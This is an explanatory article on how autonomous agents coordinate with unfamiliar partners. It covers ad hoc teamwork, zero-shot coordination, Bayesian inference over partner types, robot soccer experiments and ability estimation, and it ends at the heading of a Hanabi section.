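# How autonomous agents coordinate with others whose intentions they do not know

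## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to reach an objective, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a program that arranges meetings for someone. These agents often have to work alongside people, robots or other programs they did not train with, without being told what the others are trying to do. An agent's *intention* is the outcome it is trying to bring about, together with the plan it is following. Sensors cannot measure an intention, so others have to infer it from behaviour, usually when they already have to act. An agent that infers wrongly chooses an action that would have been right for a different partner, which loses points in a card game and can cause a crash on a road.

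Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and game theory have studied this problem under several names and with assumptions that sometimes differ. The smallest example of the difficulty has two robots and one decision.

### Two robots in a corridor

Two robots come towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each must step to its own left or its own right, both at the same moment, with no signal beforehand. If both step right they pass, and if both step left they pass. If one steps left and the other right, they are still face to face and they collide. Count a pass as 1 and a collision as 0, for both robots alike:

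| | Robot B steps left | Robot B steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A steps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot A steps right** | 0 | 1 |

When two robots meet head-on, "keep left" and "keep right" are both optimal rules, provided both robots follow the same one. Each rule is a *convention*, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if all parties use it. Suppose two companies build such robots, and each tests its robots only with one another. One fleet ends up keeping right and the other keeping left, and both score perfectly in the laboratory, but robots from different fleets collide every time they meet. If each company's convention is in effect a coin toss, half of all such pairings fail. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly this example. Its robots learn by practising with copies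 of themselves, settle at random on swerving left or right, and crash half the time when they meet robots from a separate training run.

Randomising does not help. If robot A steps right with probability $p$ and robot B with probability $q$, they pass with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If A has no idea which convention B uses, it can only assume $q = 1/2$, and the probability of passing is then $1/2$ whatever $p$ is. To improve its chances in a single meeting, A needs help from outside the table.

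The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends should go if they lose each other in New York City and cannot get in touch. The payoff table is like the one for the corridor, but with many more rows. People can still often choose the same place, because some places stand out and each friend expects the other to notice the same ones. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*, and the question AI researchers now ask about machines comes from his puzzle. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) points out that focal points typically depend on labels that carry meaning because the parties share a context. Two robots from different companies may not share one.

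### Four things one may not know about a partner

A partner's goal, policy, conventions and abilities are easy to confuse. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history it may have observed. Knowing any one of the four leaves much unknown about the others.

Agents can know each other's goals and still fail to coordinate. In the corridor, each robot knows that the other wants to get past, and they crash anyway. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a richer case, in which a cyclist falls in a park abroad and several strangers run to help. They all want the same thing, but nobody knows who has a phone, who has trained in first aid, or who speaks which language.

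Knowing that a robot follows a convention reveals even less. A robot that keeps right in corridors could be heading anywhere, and keeping right doesn't indicate whether it waits at doors. Knowing that a robot is able to lift one end of a table also doesn't show whether it will lift, or which end it will go to.

The policy is the most informative of the four because it fixes every action the partner takes, and therefore every convention it follows, but it does not explain those actions. A robot whose rule is "drive to the dock each evening" may go there to charge or to transfer data, so a helper who wants to save it the trip does not know whether to bring a battery or a cable. Similarly, if the robot's policy is never to use the lift, the helper cannot tell from the policy whether the robot is unable to press the button or has orders not to.

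### A model of acting together on partial information

Most of the work on shared tasks starts from one mathematical model, the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, motivate it with two robots that push a box together, where time spent talking is time not spent pushing. The model consists of:

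- agents $i = 1, \dots, N$;
- a set $S$ of states of the world, and a distribution $b_0$ from which the first state comes;
- a set $A_i$ of actions for each agent; one action from every agent makes a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that state $s'$ follows when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, a single number that all agents receive;
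- a set $\Omega_i$ of observations for each agent, and probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$ that the agents observe $o = (o_1, \dots, o_N)$ after joint action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- a horizon $T$, the last time step.

At each step agent $i$ sees its own observation and nobody else's. Its history $\tau_i$ is the list of its own past actions and observations, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. For two agents, the expected total reward is

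$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

In the corridor there is one state, nothing to observe and a single decision, and $R$ is the table above.

A *best response* to a partner policy $\pi_2$ is a policy that scores highest when paired with it, $\arg\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. For example, the best response to a robot that keeps right is to keep right too. *Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. *Cross-play* means testing agents from separate training runs or separate builders together. If run 1 produced the pair $(\pi_1^{(1)}, \pi_2^{(1)})$ and run 2 produced $(\pi_1^{(2)}, \pi_2^{(2)})$, then $J(\pi_1^{(1)}, \pi_2^{(2)})$ is a cross-play score. The corridor robots score 1 in self-play and on average $1/2$ in cross-play.

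Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but it fails here. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, as Treutlein and colleagues note, all optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents, so it does not matter which one the program finds. When the players share a reward, optimal policies may not be interchangeable, and the choice between them matters a great deal.

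Dec-POMDPs are also computationally hard. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem with two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm therefore exists, and exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This difficulty is the one faced by a single planner who writes every agent's policy in advance. A faster solver would not help in the corridor, where anyone can find both optima by looking at the table.

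### Inferring a partner from its actions

If the robots meet more than once, each can learn from what the other did. The standard method begins with a list of *types*, each of which is a complete policy that the other agent might be following. The idea goes back to John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s on games in which players lack information about each other. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) treat a type as a black-box program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. The program can work in any way internally, and it may learn. Because it gives probabilities for every possible history, the agent can plan for situations it has not yet seen.

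Bayes' rule turns observed actions into a belief over the list. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\Pr(\theta \mid H^t) = \eta \, P(\theta) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi_j(a_j^k \mid H^k, \theta).$$

$j$ is the partner and $\theta$ is one type on the list. $H^t$ is the history of both agents' actions up to time $t$, and $H^k$ is the part of that history up to time $k$. $P(\theta)$ is the *prior*, the probability the agent gives to $\theta$ before it has seen anything. The factor $\pi_j(a_j^k \mid H^k, \theta)$ is the probability that a partner of type $\theta$ would have taken the action that $j$ took at time $k$, and $\eta$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all the types add up to 1.

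Suppose a robot meets the same partner in the corridor every morning and considers two types, one that steps right 90% of the time and one that steps left 90% of the time. It starts at even odds. After it sees one step to the right, the first type has probability 0.9, which is enough to choose a side sensibly. After two, the probability is $0.81/(0.81 + 0.01)$, about 0.99. Because the update multiplies probabilities, a type that gives probability zero to something the partner does even once drops to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again.

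The agent then has to act on the belief. *E-HBA* (2019) sets out the usual rule, which in simplified form is to choose the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$E(a_i) = \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid H^t) \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid H^t, \theta) \, Q(a_i, a_j),$$

where $Q(a_i, a_j)$ is the payoff from the two actions now plus the best the agent expects to collect over the rest of its planning horizon. This is a best response to a belief, so it can only be as good as the belief is.

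Albrecht and colleagues found that the prior can change payoffs over the long run, even when the agent can quickly identify its partner's type. They tested ten ways to set the prior on 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. When the partner was a randomly generated type, the true type was always on the agent's list, and the agent often identified it within three to five rounds. They explain the lasting effect by noting that different priors lead to different first moves, and the partner reacts to those moves, so play develops differently. When the agent looked further ahead, the effect sometimes shrank and sometimes grew. These conditions were favourable because the true type may not be on the agent's list at all. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) distinguishes the types that a user supplies from the true ones, which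 the agent does not know, and nothing guarantees that the supplied types include the true ones.

Somebody still has to write the types. One common way is to derive them from goals, with the *noisily rational model*:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, Q_g(s, a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta \, Q_g(s, a'))}.$$

The left side is the probability that an agent with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect, given that goal, if it takes $a$ now and acts well afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions $a'$ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coefficient $\beta \geq 0$ sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. At $\beta = 0$, every action is equally likely. If one of two actions has value 1 and the other 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$.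 As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that the agent picks an action with the highest value approaches 1.

*Inverse planning* uses this formula in Bayes' rule, with goals in place of types, to infer an agent's goal from how sensible its observed actions would be under each possible goal. For example, a colleague who is equally likely to be walking to the coffee machine or the exit turns left. Turning left is worth 1 and turning right 0 if the goal is coffee, and the values are reversed if the goal is the exit. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ gives coffee a probability of 73%, while one who assumes $\beta = 3$ gives it 95%. Assuming too high a $\beta$ therefore makes an observer overconfident.

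The model also cannot predict conventions from the values of a goal alone. In the corridor, left and right have equal value for a partner who has no idea what the other robot will do, so the formula gives them equal probability at every $\beta$. Predicting a convention requires other information, such as a record of what the partner did last time.

### Three ways to pose the problem

Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied a single agent that joins an existing team it does not know, in robot soccer. Every member brings its own skills, strategies and coordination mechanisms, and no outside organiser imposes a common scheme. Five years later Stone and colleagues turned this kind of situation into a general challenge and gave it the name that stuck, *ad hoc teamwork*: build one agent that works well with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination.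 They also proposed a way to compare two candidates, $a_0$ and $a_1$, given a domain $D$ of tasks and a pool $A$ of possible teammates:

1. Sample a task $d$ from $D$, for instance a soccer match against a particular opponent.
2. Draw at random a team of at least two agents from $A$ whose expected score on $d$ reaches a set minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put $a_0$ in the empty place, run the task, and add the score to $a_0$'s total.
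5. Put $a_1$ in the same place, run the task, and add the score to $a_1$'s total.
6. Repeat from step 1. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate in domain $D$ over pool $A$.

The minimum in step 2 ensures that the original team could do the job, so a candidate does not lose points for joining a hopeless team. Both candidates know $D$ and $A$ but not which teammates they will get. Their scores depend heavily on the pool $A$. If every robot in the corridor's pool keeps right, a machine that can only step right gets full marks. Stone and colleagues treat broadening the pool as a way to make the challenge harder, which is reasonable for research, but a score therefore means little without a description of the pool. The procedure also does not specify how many repetitions to run, although the scores may be random.

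*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists among its defining assumptions that the agents have not coordinated before, that they share a common objective, and that the newcomer cannot reprogram its teammates. The newcomer can still influence them. In an example that Stone and colleagues discuss, one agent knows which of three slot-machine arms pays best. Its teammate can reach only the two poorer arms and always pulls the one with the best average so far. The first agent then has to choose between pulling the best arm and pulling a poorer one whose result would teach its teammate something.

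In *zero-shot coordination*, designers must choose a training rule so that agents trained independently with it work together the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues imagine several firms whose self-driving cars will meet in novel traffic situations. The firms can agree on a training rule, but they cannot coordinate on the policies it produces. Each car's policy is final before the meeting, and there is no time to update it.

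Giving the corridor robots a third option, slowing to a crawl, shows how zero-shot coordination differs from ad hoc teamwork. Suppose two crawling robots squeeze past each other late, for a payoff of 0.8, but a crawling robot and a stepping robot still collide. An ad hoc designer facing a pool of half left-keepers and half right-keepers should pick a side and accept an expected payoff of $1/2$ in a single meeting, since nobody in that pool crawls. Zero-shot designers should both choose to crawl, because without shared labels they can't distinguish left from right, and crawling is the only option they can both single out. Treutlein and colleagues draw this contrast with a game about levers, and Hu and colleagues' training rule, other-play, looks for options of this kind. Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all rewards are identical.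 That fits how researchers test the agents, but it leaves out the assumption that the partner's designer is solving the same problem, which is what makes crawling sensible.

In the third formulation, an agent helps a partner, often a person, and the reward $R(s, a; g)$ depends on a goal $g$ that only the partner knows. The helper earns the same reward but cannot compute it, so it has to infer the goal while it helps. Researchers call the formal version of this problem an assistance game.

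| | Shared reward | Time to adapt | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc teamwork | A common objective; some versions add individual goals that do not conflict with it | Yes, during the interaction | Perhaps none; if a channel exists, its protocol may be unknown |
| Zero-shot coordination | Identical for all agents | None after training | Only through actions that the task itself provides |
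| Assistance with a hidden goal | Identical, but only the partner knows the goal behind it | Yes, and the helper needs it | The partner's actions are evidence; some versions allow questions |

Real encounters fit the first column least well. Mirsky and colleagues allow for a footballer whose contract pays a bonus for goals, as long as the bonus does not conflict with the team's objective. Two drivers at a merge fit less easily, because both want to avoid a crash but each would like to go first.

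## Robot soccer: recognising what kind of teammate one has

Soccer fits ad hoc teamwork better than most real encounters do, because all the players on a side want to win and the rules define winning. A player that joins strangers just doesn't know how they play. RoboCup, a yearly competition for robot soccer teams, tested how robots handle this in its drop-in player challenges. Normally one laboratory programs a whole side, but in a drop-in game the organisers form each side from different laboratories' robots, which have to play together without having practised. A robot may pass to a teammate that was about to run the other way, or stay back to defend when everyone else does too.

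MacAlpine and colleagues ran such games in three RoboCup leagues in 2013. The games are a large test but an imprecise measure of teamwork, since a robot with a hard shot can help its side win while ignoring its teammates. In *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, Barrett and Stone (2015) used a shorter game called half-field offense to study more closely how a player could learn about its teammates.

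The game runs in RoboCup's two-dimensional simulator. Attackers start with the ball near the halfway line and try to score against defenders and a goalkeeper. They lose if the ball leaves the defenders' half, if the defence captures it, or if 50 seconds pass without a goal. Barrett and Stone used a small version with two attackers against two defenders and a full version with four against five, counting the goalkeeper as a defender in both. They controlled one attacker. The others came from seven existing programs: six of the top eight entries in the 2013 competition, and agent2d, a publicly released program that many teams in the league build on. None of the programs was designed for ad hoc teamwork. Some only behave properly in a team of eleven, so Barrett and Stone fielded all eleven players and kept the spare ones away from the action.

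### PLASTIC, step by step

The method they tested belongs to a family called PLASTIC, short for "Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation". The soccer version, PLASTIC-Policy, works as follows:

1. The agent plays with each known team and records what happened as a list of entries $(s, a, r, s')$: the state, its own action, the reward, and the next state. In half-field offense it played 100,000 episodes with each team.
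2. From each team's records it computes a policy for playing with that team. It starts with every value $Q(s,a)$ at zero and repeatedly sets $Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ over the stored entries, where $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The policy takes the action with the highest value.
3. From the same records it builds a rough model of how the team moves. To predict what the team will do in a state, the agent looks up the most similar stored state and reads off what followed.
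4. When it joins an unknown team, it starts with a prior over the known ones. After each action it compares the players' new positions with each model's prediction, and shifts its belief towards the teams whose models did well.
5. It follows the policy that belongs to the most probable team, and goes back to step 4.

The agent chose among soccer moves such as shooting, dribbling or passing to a particular teammate, rather than individual kicks and turns. It gained 1,000 points for a goal, and lost 1,000 for a failed attack and 1 for every time step.

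A related method, PLASTIC-Model, skips step 2. It keeps only the models and plans during play by using them to predict what teammates would do. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues present the two methods as forms of one approach in *Making Friends on the Fly*. Planning with models suits worlds with a limited number of states, and Barrett and Stone say it could not handle soccer.

Step 4 is easiest to follow with Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent knows two types of teammate, a passer and a dribbler, and gives each a prior of one half. Its teammate has the ball in a position where the passer would pass with probability 0.7 and the dribbler with probability 0.2. The teammate passes. The probability that it is a passer becomes

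$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.35}{0.45} \approx 0.78.$$

If a similar position comes up and the teammate passes again, the probability rises to $0.49/(0.49 + 0.04)$, about 0.92.

PLASTIC-Policy does not actually use Bayes' rule, because a rough model will sooner or later give almost no probability to something that the right team does, and one such miss could eliminate that team. Barrett and Stone instead multiply each team's weight by $1 - \eta(1 - P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the team's model gave to what happened and $\eta = 0.1$, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Even a model that gave probability zero loses only a tenth of its weight. The two updates treat the passer very differently:

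| Probability that the teammate is a passer | Bayes' rule | PLASTIC-Policy's update |
|---|---|---|
| Before any pass | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one pass | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| After two passes | 0.92 | 0.53 |

The cautious update would need 48 passes in a row to exceed the 0.92 that Bayes' rule reaches after two. This slowness matters less than it might seem, because the agent updates after every action and step 5 depends only on which team is ahead. After one pass the passer is slightly ahead, and the agent plays as though it were certain. It never picks a compromise that would do reasonably well with either type, whereas the rule in the previous section can, because it weights each action's value by the belief.

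The cautious update also has a bias. Suppose a teammate passes 60% of the time and otherwise dribbles, and the list contains two types, the true one and one that always passes. The true type gives the observed actions an average probability of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, while the type that always passes averages 0.6, so over a long run the update settles on the wrong type. Bayes' rule would eliminate "always passes" at the first dribble. Tolerance for bad models can therefore favour models whose predictions are too certain, though nothing suggests that this happened in the soccer experiments.

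### What the soccer experiments measured

Barrett and Stone ran 1,000 trials. In each, the agent played a series of games with one of the seven teams, chosen at random, and they counted how often the team scored. They compared PLASTIC-Policy with an agent that knew which team it was on, an agent that picked one of the seven policies at random, and an agent with a single policy trained on the pooled records of all seven teams. A fourth agent treated the choice of policy as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying out the seven policies and favouring those that had led to goals. They also measured how the team did with the agent's place left empty.

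In both versions, PLASTIC-Policy soon matched the agent that knew its team, within the 25 episodes that Barrett and Stone plot. It beat the pooled policy from the start in the small game and from about the fourth episode in the full one. The slot-machine agent improved very slowly. After 100 episodes it scored 37.7% of the time in the small game and 34.1% in the full one. It learns only from whether each episode ends in a goal, which is mostly luck. It takes several hundred episodes of each policy to distinguish one that scores 43% of the time from one that scores 38%. PLASTIC-Policy instead learns from how its teammates move, many times in every episode.

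Recognising the team improved scoring modestly. In the small game, the side scored 19.0% of the time with the agent's place empty, and roughly 34% to 44% of the time with any of the plotted agents, including the one that picked policies at random. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a second attacker at all, and knowing the teammate added at most ten percentage points. In the full game, the side scored 29.0% of the time with the place empty, and the best and worst plotted agents differed by about eight percentage points.

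A more serious limit is that the agent had already played 100,000 episodes with every team it could meet. The experiment therefore tests whether it can recognise familiar teammates, which is much easier than playing with unfamiliar ones. The agent also received exact positions and speeds, without the sensor noise that the simulator normally adds.

Barrett and colleagues looked at real strangers in a simpler game, in which four hunters on a grid have to surround a moving prey. Their teammates were 29 programs that students had written for a course. To describe how much an agent knows about a teammate before they meet, they compare its predictions with uniform guessing:

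$$K = 1 - \frac{JS(T, \text{Pred})}{JS(T, U)}.$$

$T$ is the teammate's true distribution over actions, $\text{Pred}$ is the predicted distribution, $U$ gives every action the same probability, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A perfect prediction scores 1, a uniform guess scores 0, and a separate formula gives negative scores to predictions worse than a uniform guess. On a 20-by-20 grid, an agent whose list held only the researchers' hand-written types scored 0.098 on average. It scored 0.301 with models learned from the student programs, and still scored 0.280 when the researchers removed the model of the program it was about to meet.

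Experience with other students' programs was nearly as useful as experience with the teammate's own program, and far more useful than types that experts had made up. This supports PLASTIC's main assumption that new teammates resemble old ones. Barrett and colleagues stress that they did nothing to make the programs alike, but the students had taken the same course and worked from the same instructions, and many teams in the RoboCup league share agent2d as a base. Robots that two companies build independently might have much less in common.

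### When beliefs about types come out right

In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy study when this kind of reasoning can be trusted. They show that, given enough time, the Bayesian update from the previous section brings the agent's predictions of future play arbitrarily close to the truth if the teammate's type never changes, is on the agent's list, and has a prior probability above zero.

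The agent's predictions become correct, but it may never learn its teammate's true type. Two types of defender might behave identically except when their team is a goal down. Until the team falls behind, the agent cannot tell them apart by observation, and it may be certain of the wrong type. The agent's own choices also affect what it can learn, because they help determine which situations arise.

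The result also fails if the teammate switches types. For example, a player might toss a coin before each move to decide whether to be an "always pass" or an "always dribble" player. The first dribble reduces the probability of "always pass" to zero, the first pass does the same to "always dribble", and no hypothesis remains. Albrecht and his co-authors analyse an alternative that adds the probabilities over time instead of multiplying them as Bayes' rule does. In this example it arrives at the correct probability of one half for each type. However, it needs types that are easy to tell apart, because if several types often take the same actions, they all get credit for those actions.

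A designer's list of types will seldom include a teammate's true type, but an agent can sometimes complete its task with a wrong list. One way to tell when it can is to compare two processes, one in which the agent plans with the true types and one in which it plans with the designer's. If the states of the two processes can be matched so that matched states always lead to matched states with the same probabilities (a relation called probabilistic bisimulation), the agent completes the task equally often and equally fast in both. Errors in the types matter only if they change what happens, so a soccer player may do worse with a type that gets a teammate's passing wrong, but not with one that gets only its celebrations wrong. Existing software for checking probabilistic systems can test for bisimulation, but only by assuming what the true types are, which the designer doesn't know.

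Bisimulation is also all or nothing. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, give a graded result for a related setting, in which a type is a point $\theta$ in a space of numerical parameters. If the agent plays the best response to an estimated type within distance $\epsilon$ of the true one, it loses at most

$$\frac{\epsilon \, \alpha \, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{I \sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}\; r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

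of the total reward it could have had. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ say how fast the rewards and the partner's behaviour change as one moves through the parameter space, and $I$, between 0 and 1, says how much the partner's actions affect what happens next. If the partner has no such influence, the second term vanishes.

The bound is weak in practice. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\max} = \alpha = \beta = 1$, so that the agent could earn at most 10 in total, and let $I = 0.5$. With an estimate within 0.01 of the truth, the agent could still lose about 7.2 of those 10 points. The estimate has to be within 0.0001 before the guaranteed limit on the loss falls to about 0.7. The bound also assumes that similar parameters produce similar behaviour, which isn't true of conventions, since nothing lies between keeping left and keeping right. Adapting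 is still the better choice, because Ghosh and colleagues also prove that in some problems an agent with one fixed policy for all partners does arbitrarily worse than one that knows its partner's type.

### Teammates who come and go

PLASTIC-Policy learns one policy for each team, which takes a lot of training when a team can mix different kinds of player. With seven kinds of player and three places to fill, there are 84 possible sets of teammates, and at 100,000 episodes each the agent would need 8.4 million episodes. Learning a policy for each team is not much use if players can also arrive and leave during the game.

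Graph-based policy learning, which Arrasy Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2021, reasons about individual players. A recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from step to step) condenses what each teammate has done so far into a short list of numbers that stands in for its type. From these a second network predicts every player's next action. A third estimates the value of a joint action as a sum of terms for single players and for pairs:

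$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{j} Q_j(a_j \mid s) + \sum_{j \neq k} Q_{jk}(a_j, a_k \mid s).$$

The agent averages this value over the predicted actions of its teammates and picks the action with the highest average. The sum gains terms when a player arrives and loses them when one leaves, so the same networks work for a team of any size. Mirsky and colleagues trace this way of choosing actions to the E-HBA rule from the previous section.

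Rahman and colleagues trained the agent in small simulated games with at most three players at a time and tested it with up to five. In those tests it did better than methods that did not model the teammates separately. The networks replace the hand-made list of types, but they learn what a teammate can be like from the ones they train with. In its original form, the method also needs access to the whole state of the game. The value is a sum over pairs of players, so it can only approximate a task in which three players have to do something together or not at all.

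### Several agents among strangers

A company is unlikely to send just one robot. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, consider a warehouse job that needs three robots, some from company A and some from company B, where company A can program only its own. They use a small game to show why training a single good ad hoc teammate and installing it on all of A's robots can fall short.

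Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The strangers choose 1 with probability $1/3$. If A controls one player, the team wins with probability $4/9$ whatever that player chooses. If A controls two players and both independently choose 1 with probability $p$, the best value is $p = 1/3$, and the team still wins with probability only $4/9$. But if A has one of its players always choose 1 and the other always choose 0, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which has probability $2/3$. The gain comes from dividing the work, which an agent trained only as the sole newcomer has had no chance to learn.

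Their algorithm, POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling), therefore trains in mixed teams, where the number of A's players changes from episode to episode. Each of A's agents condenses its own observations and actions into a list of numbers describing the team, which its policy uses as an extra input. During training, another network is trained to reconstruct from that list what the other players saw and did, so the list has to carry information about them. After training, this network is no longer needed, and each agent uses only what it can see for itself. POAM also uses the strangers' experience in learning to estimate how good a situation is, which helps early in training, when the strangers play better than A's agents.

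Wang and colleagues tested POAM on a simulated hunt with three predators and on four battle tasks from the video game StarCraft II. The unfamiliar teammates were trained with five standard algorithms for training teams. POAM ended with higher scores than every rival method on three of the five tasks. On two of the larger battles, an otherwise similar method that did not model its teammates matched POAM after enough training. Using copies of an agent that had trained as the only newcomer worked on some tasks but did badly on others.

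Wang and colleagues then tested POAM with teams it had not met. Both POAM and the version without teammate modelling scored lower than before, but POAM kept a clear lead on three tasks and a small one on the other two. In the main version of this test, the new teams were trained with the same five algorithms as the earlier ones, but started from different random numbers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that such teams develop incompatible habits, but they are still more similar to the training partners than a robot from another company would be. POAM's agents all share one network and cannot communicate with each other, and Wang and colleagues expect them to struggle with tasks that need very different roles.

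### Guarantees from past data

All the methods so far aim for a high average score, and none guarantees that the agent will avoid a particular kind of harm while it works out who its partner is. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues try to add such a guarantee. They build on a framework that Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019, in which the user defines acceptable behaviour and the algorithm returns a policy only if the data show, at a chosen confidence level, that the policy meets that definition. Otherwise it returns "no solution".

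The method needs records of past play with the teammates, a set of candidate policies, a list of possible teammate types, and a measure $g$ of good behaviour with a required minimum $d$. It uses part of the records to estimate how the world responds to actions and which listed type best fits each teammate. It uses the rest to estimate how each policy would have scored on $g$, and to compute a lower limit that the policy's true average score exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. It discards policies whose limit is below $d$ and returns the remaining policy with the highest expected reward.

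The hard step is to judge a candidate from games that another policy played. The standard device is to weight each recorded game by

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

so that games the candidate would have been likely to play count for more. The teammates' probabilities appear above and below the line and cancel, provided that the teammates behave the same with the new policy as with the old. The weights are wildly uneven. If the candidate is one and a half times as likely to take each of 25 recorded actions, that game counts about 25,000 times. Zorzi and colleagues reduce the problem by predicting each candidate's score from the estimated world and teammate types, and using the weighted records only to correct the prediction's errors.

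A wrong type list does less harm in this arrangement than in the other methods. The correction removes the prediction's errors on average, whatever their source, so a bad guess about the teammate makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. The method will then return "no solution" more often in cases where an agent that trusted the guess would have acted.

Zorzi and colleagues compared the method with the check to a version that skips it and takes the candidate with the best estimated reward. In a small three-player coordination game, where $g$ rewarded agreement, the unchecked version chose a policy below the standard in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the amount of data, while the checked version never did. In a two-player variant of blackjack, the checked version needed about 5,000 recorded episodes before it began to return policies. With less data and the looser of two statistical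 tests, it occasionally accepted a bad policy.

The largest test was a foraging game in which players collect food together, with more than 31,000 combinations of state and action. With 10,000 episodes, the checked version returned a policy about three-quarters of the time and never chose a bad one. But the standard in this game was the reward itself, and the unchecked version also made no bad choices with 5,000 or more episodes, so the guarantee added little once there was enough data to use it. The method is most useful when the reward and the standard conflict.

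The guarantee covers an average over many episodes, so a policy that meets a limit on collisions can still cause one in any given episode. It also assumes that the teammates will keep behaving as they did in the records, so a software update to the other company's robots would void it without warning.

### Estimating ability instead of type

A type describes how a partner acts in one task, so most of that knowledge is lost when the task changes, even if the partner is the same. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, instead estimate what the partner is able to do, because that carries over between tasks. In their example, a person leaves a household robot to carry a bulky object. The person may prefer this or may be unable to lift the object, and the robot should rule out handing it over only if the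 person can't lift it.

One method describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as "can pick things up in the kitchen". The robot is given the shared goal. After each task, it draws 500 possible lists at random. For each list, it works out the plan the two would have followed if the list were true, and keeps the list if that plan is close enough to what happened. It then treats the partner as having every ability that appears in more than half of the kept lists, and plans the next task accordingly.

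In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates were almost free of errors after five tasks. The simulated person could overrule the robot when its action did not fit the person's own plan, and at first overruled about 75% of the robot's actions. After five tasks, the share fell to under 30% with a partner that had most of the abilities and under 5% with one that had few.

The method had more difficulty with people. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 participants in 225 rounds of the cooking game Overcooked, where each participant had to play without certain abilities, such as handling vegetables. People often did not follow the plan that the robot computed, even when it used the correct list of their abilities, so it discarded that list along with the wrong ones and usually kept fewer than ten. It got between 46% and 75% of the abilities wrong, depending on the restriction, compared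 with 50% for random guessing. A second version of the method computes up to 50 different plans for each list and keeps the list if any of them resembles what the person did. This reduced the errors to between 27% and 39%.

The improvement is large, but simply assuming that everyone can do everything is almost as accurate. Overcooked has ten abilities in this study, and a participant who could not handle vegetables lacked three of them: lettuce, onion and tomato. A robot that made this assumption would have been wrong about 30% of the abilities, compared with 29% for the better version of the method. The comparison is not entirely fair, because overestimating people's abilities has different consequences from underestimating them, and a robot that always overestimates will keep assigning people work they cannot do.

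In the same game, Overcooked, the robot estimated the abilities of simulated partners better and did assign them fewer impossible actions. But two of the three kinds of partner still overruled it about as often as before. Overcooked usually allows several equally good ways to prepare a dish. A partner that can fetch both the tomato and the lettuce may start with either, and the robot cannot predict which from the partner's abilities alone.

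## Hanabi: coordinating without an agreed convention

Players of the card game Hanabi face the same uncertainty on almost every turn about which of several equally good moves a partner will make. They share one score, so they have no reason to mislead each other, but they can exchange very little information and have to work out what each other's moves mean. Researchers use the game mainly to study zero-shot coordination between agents trained separately by the same method.

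### What a hint means

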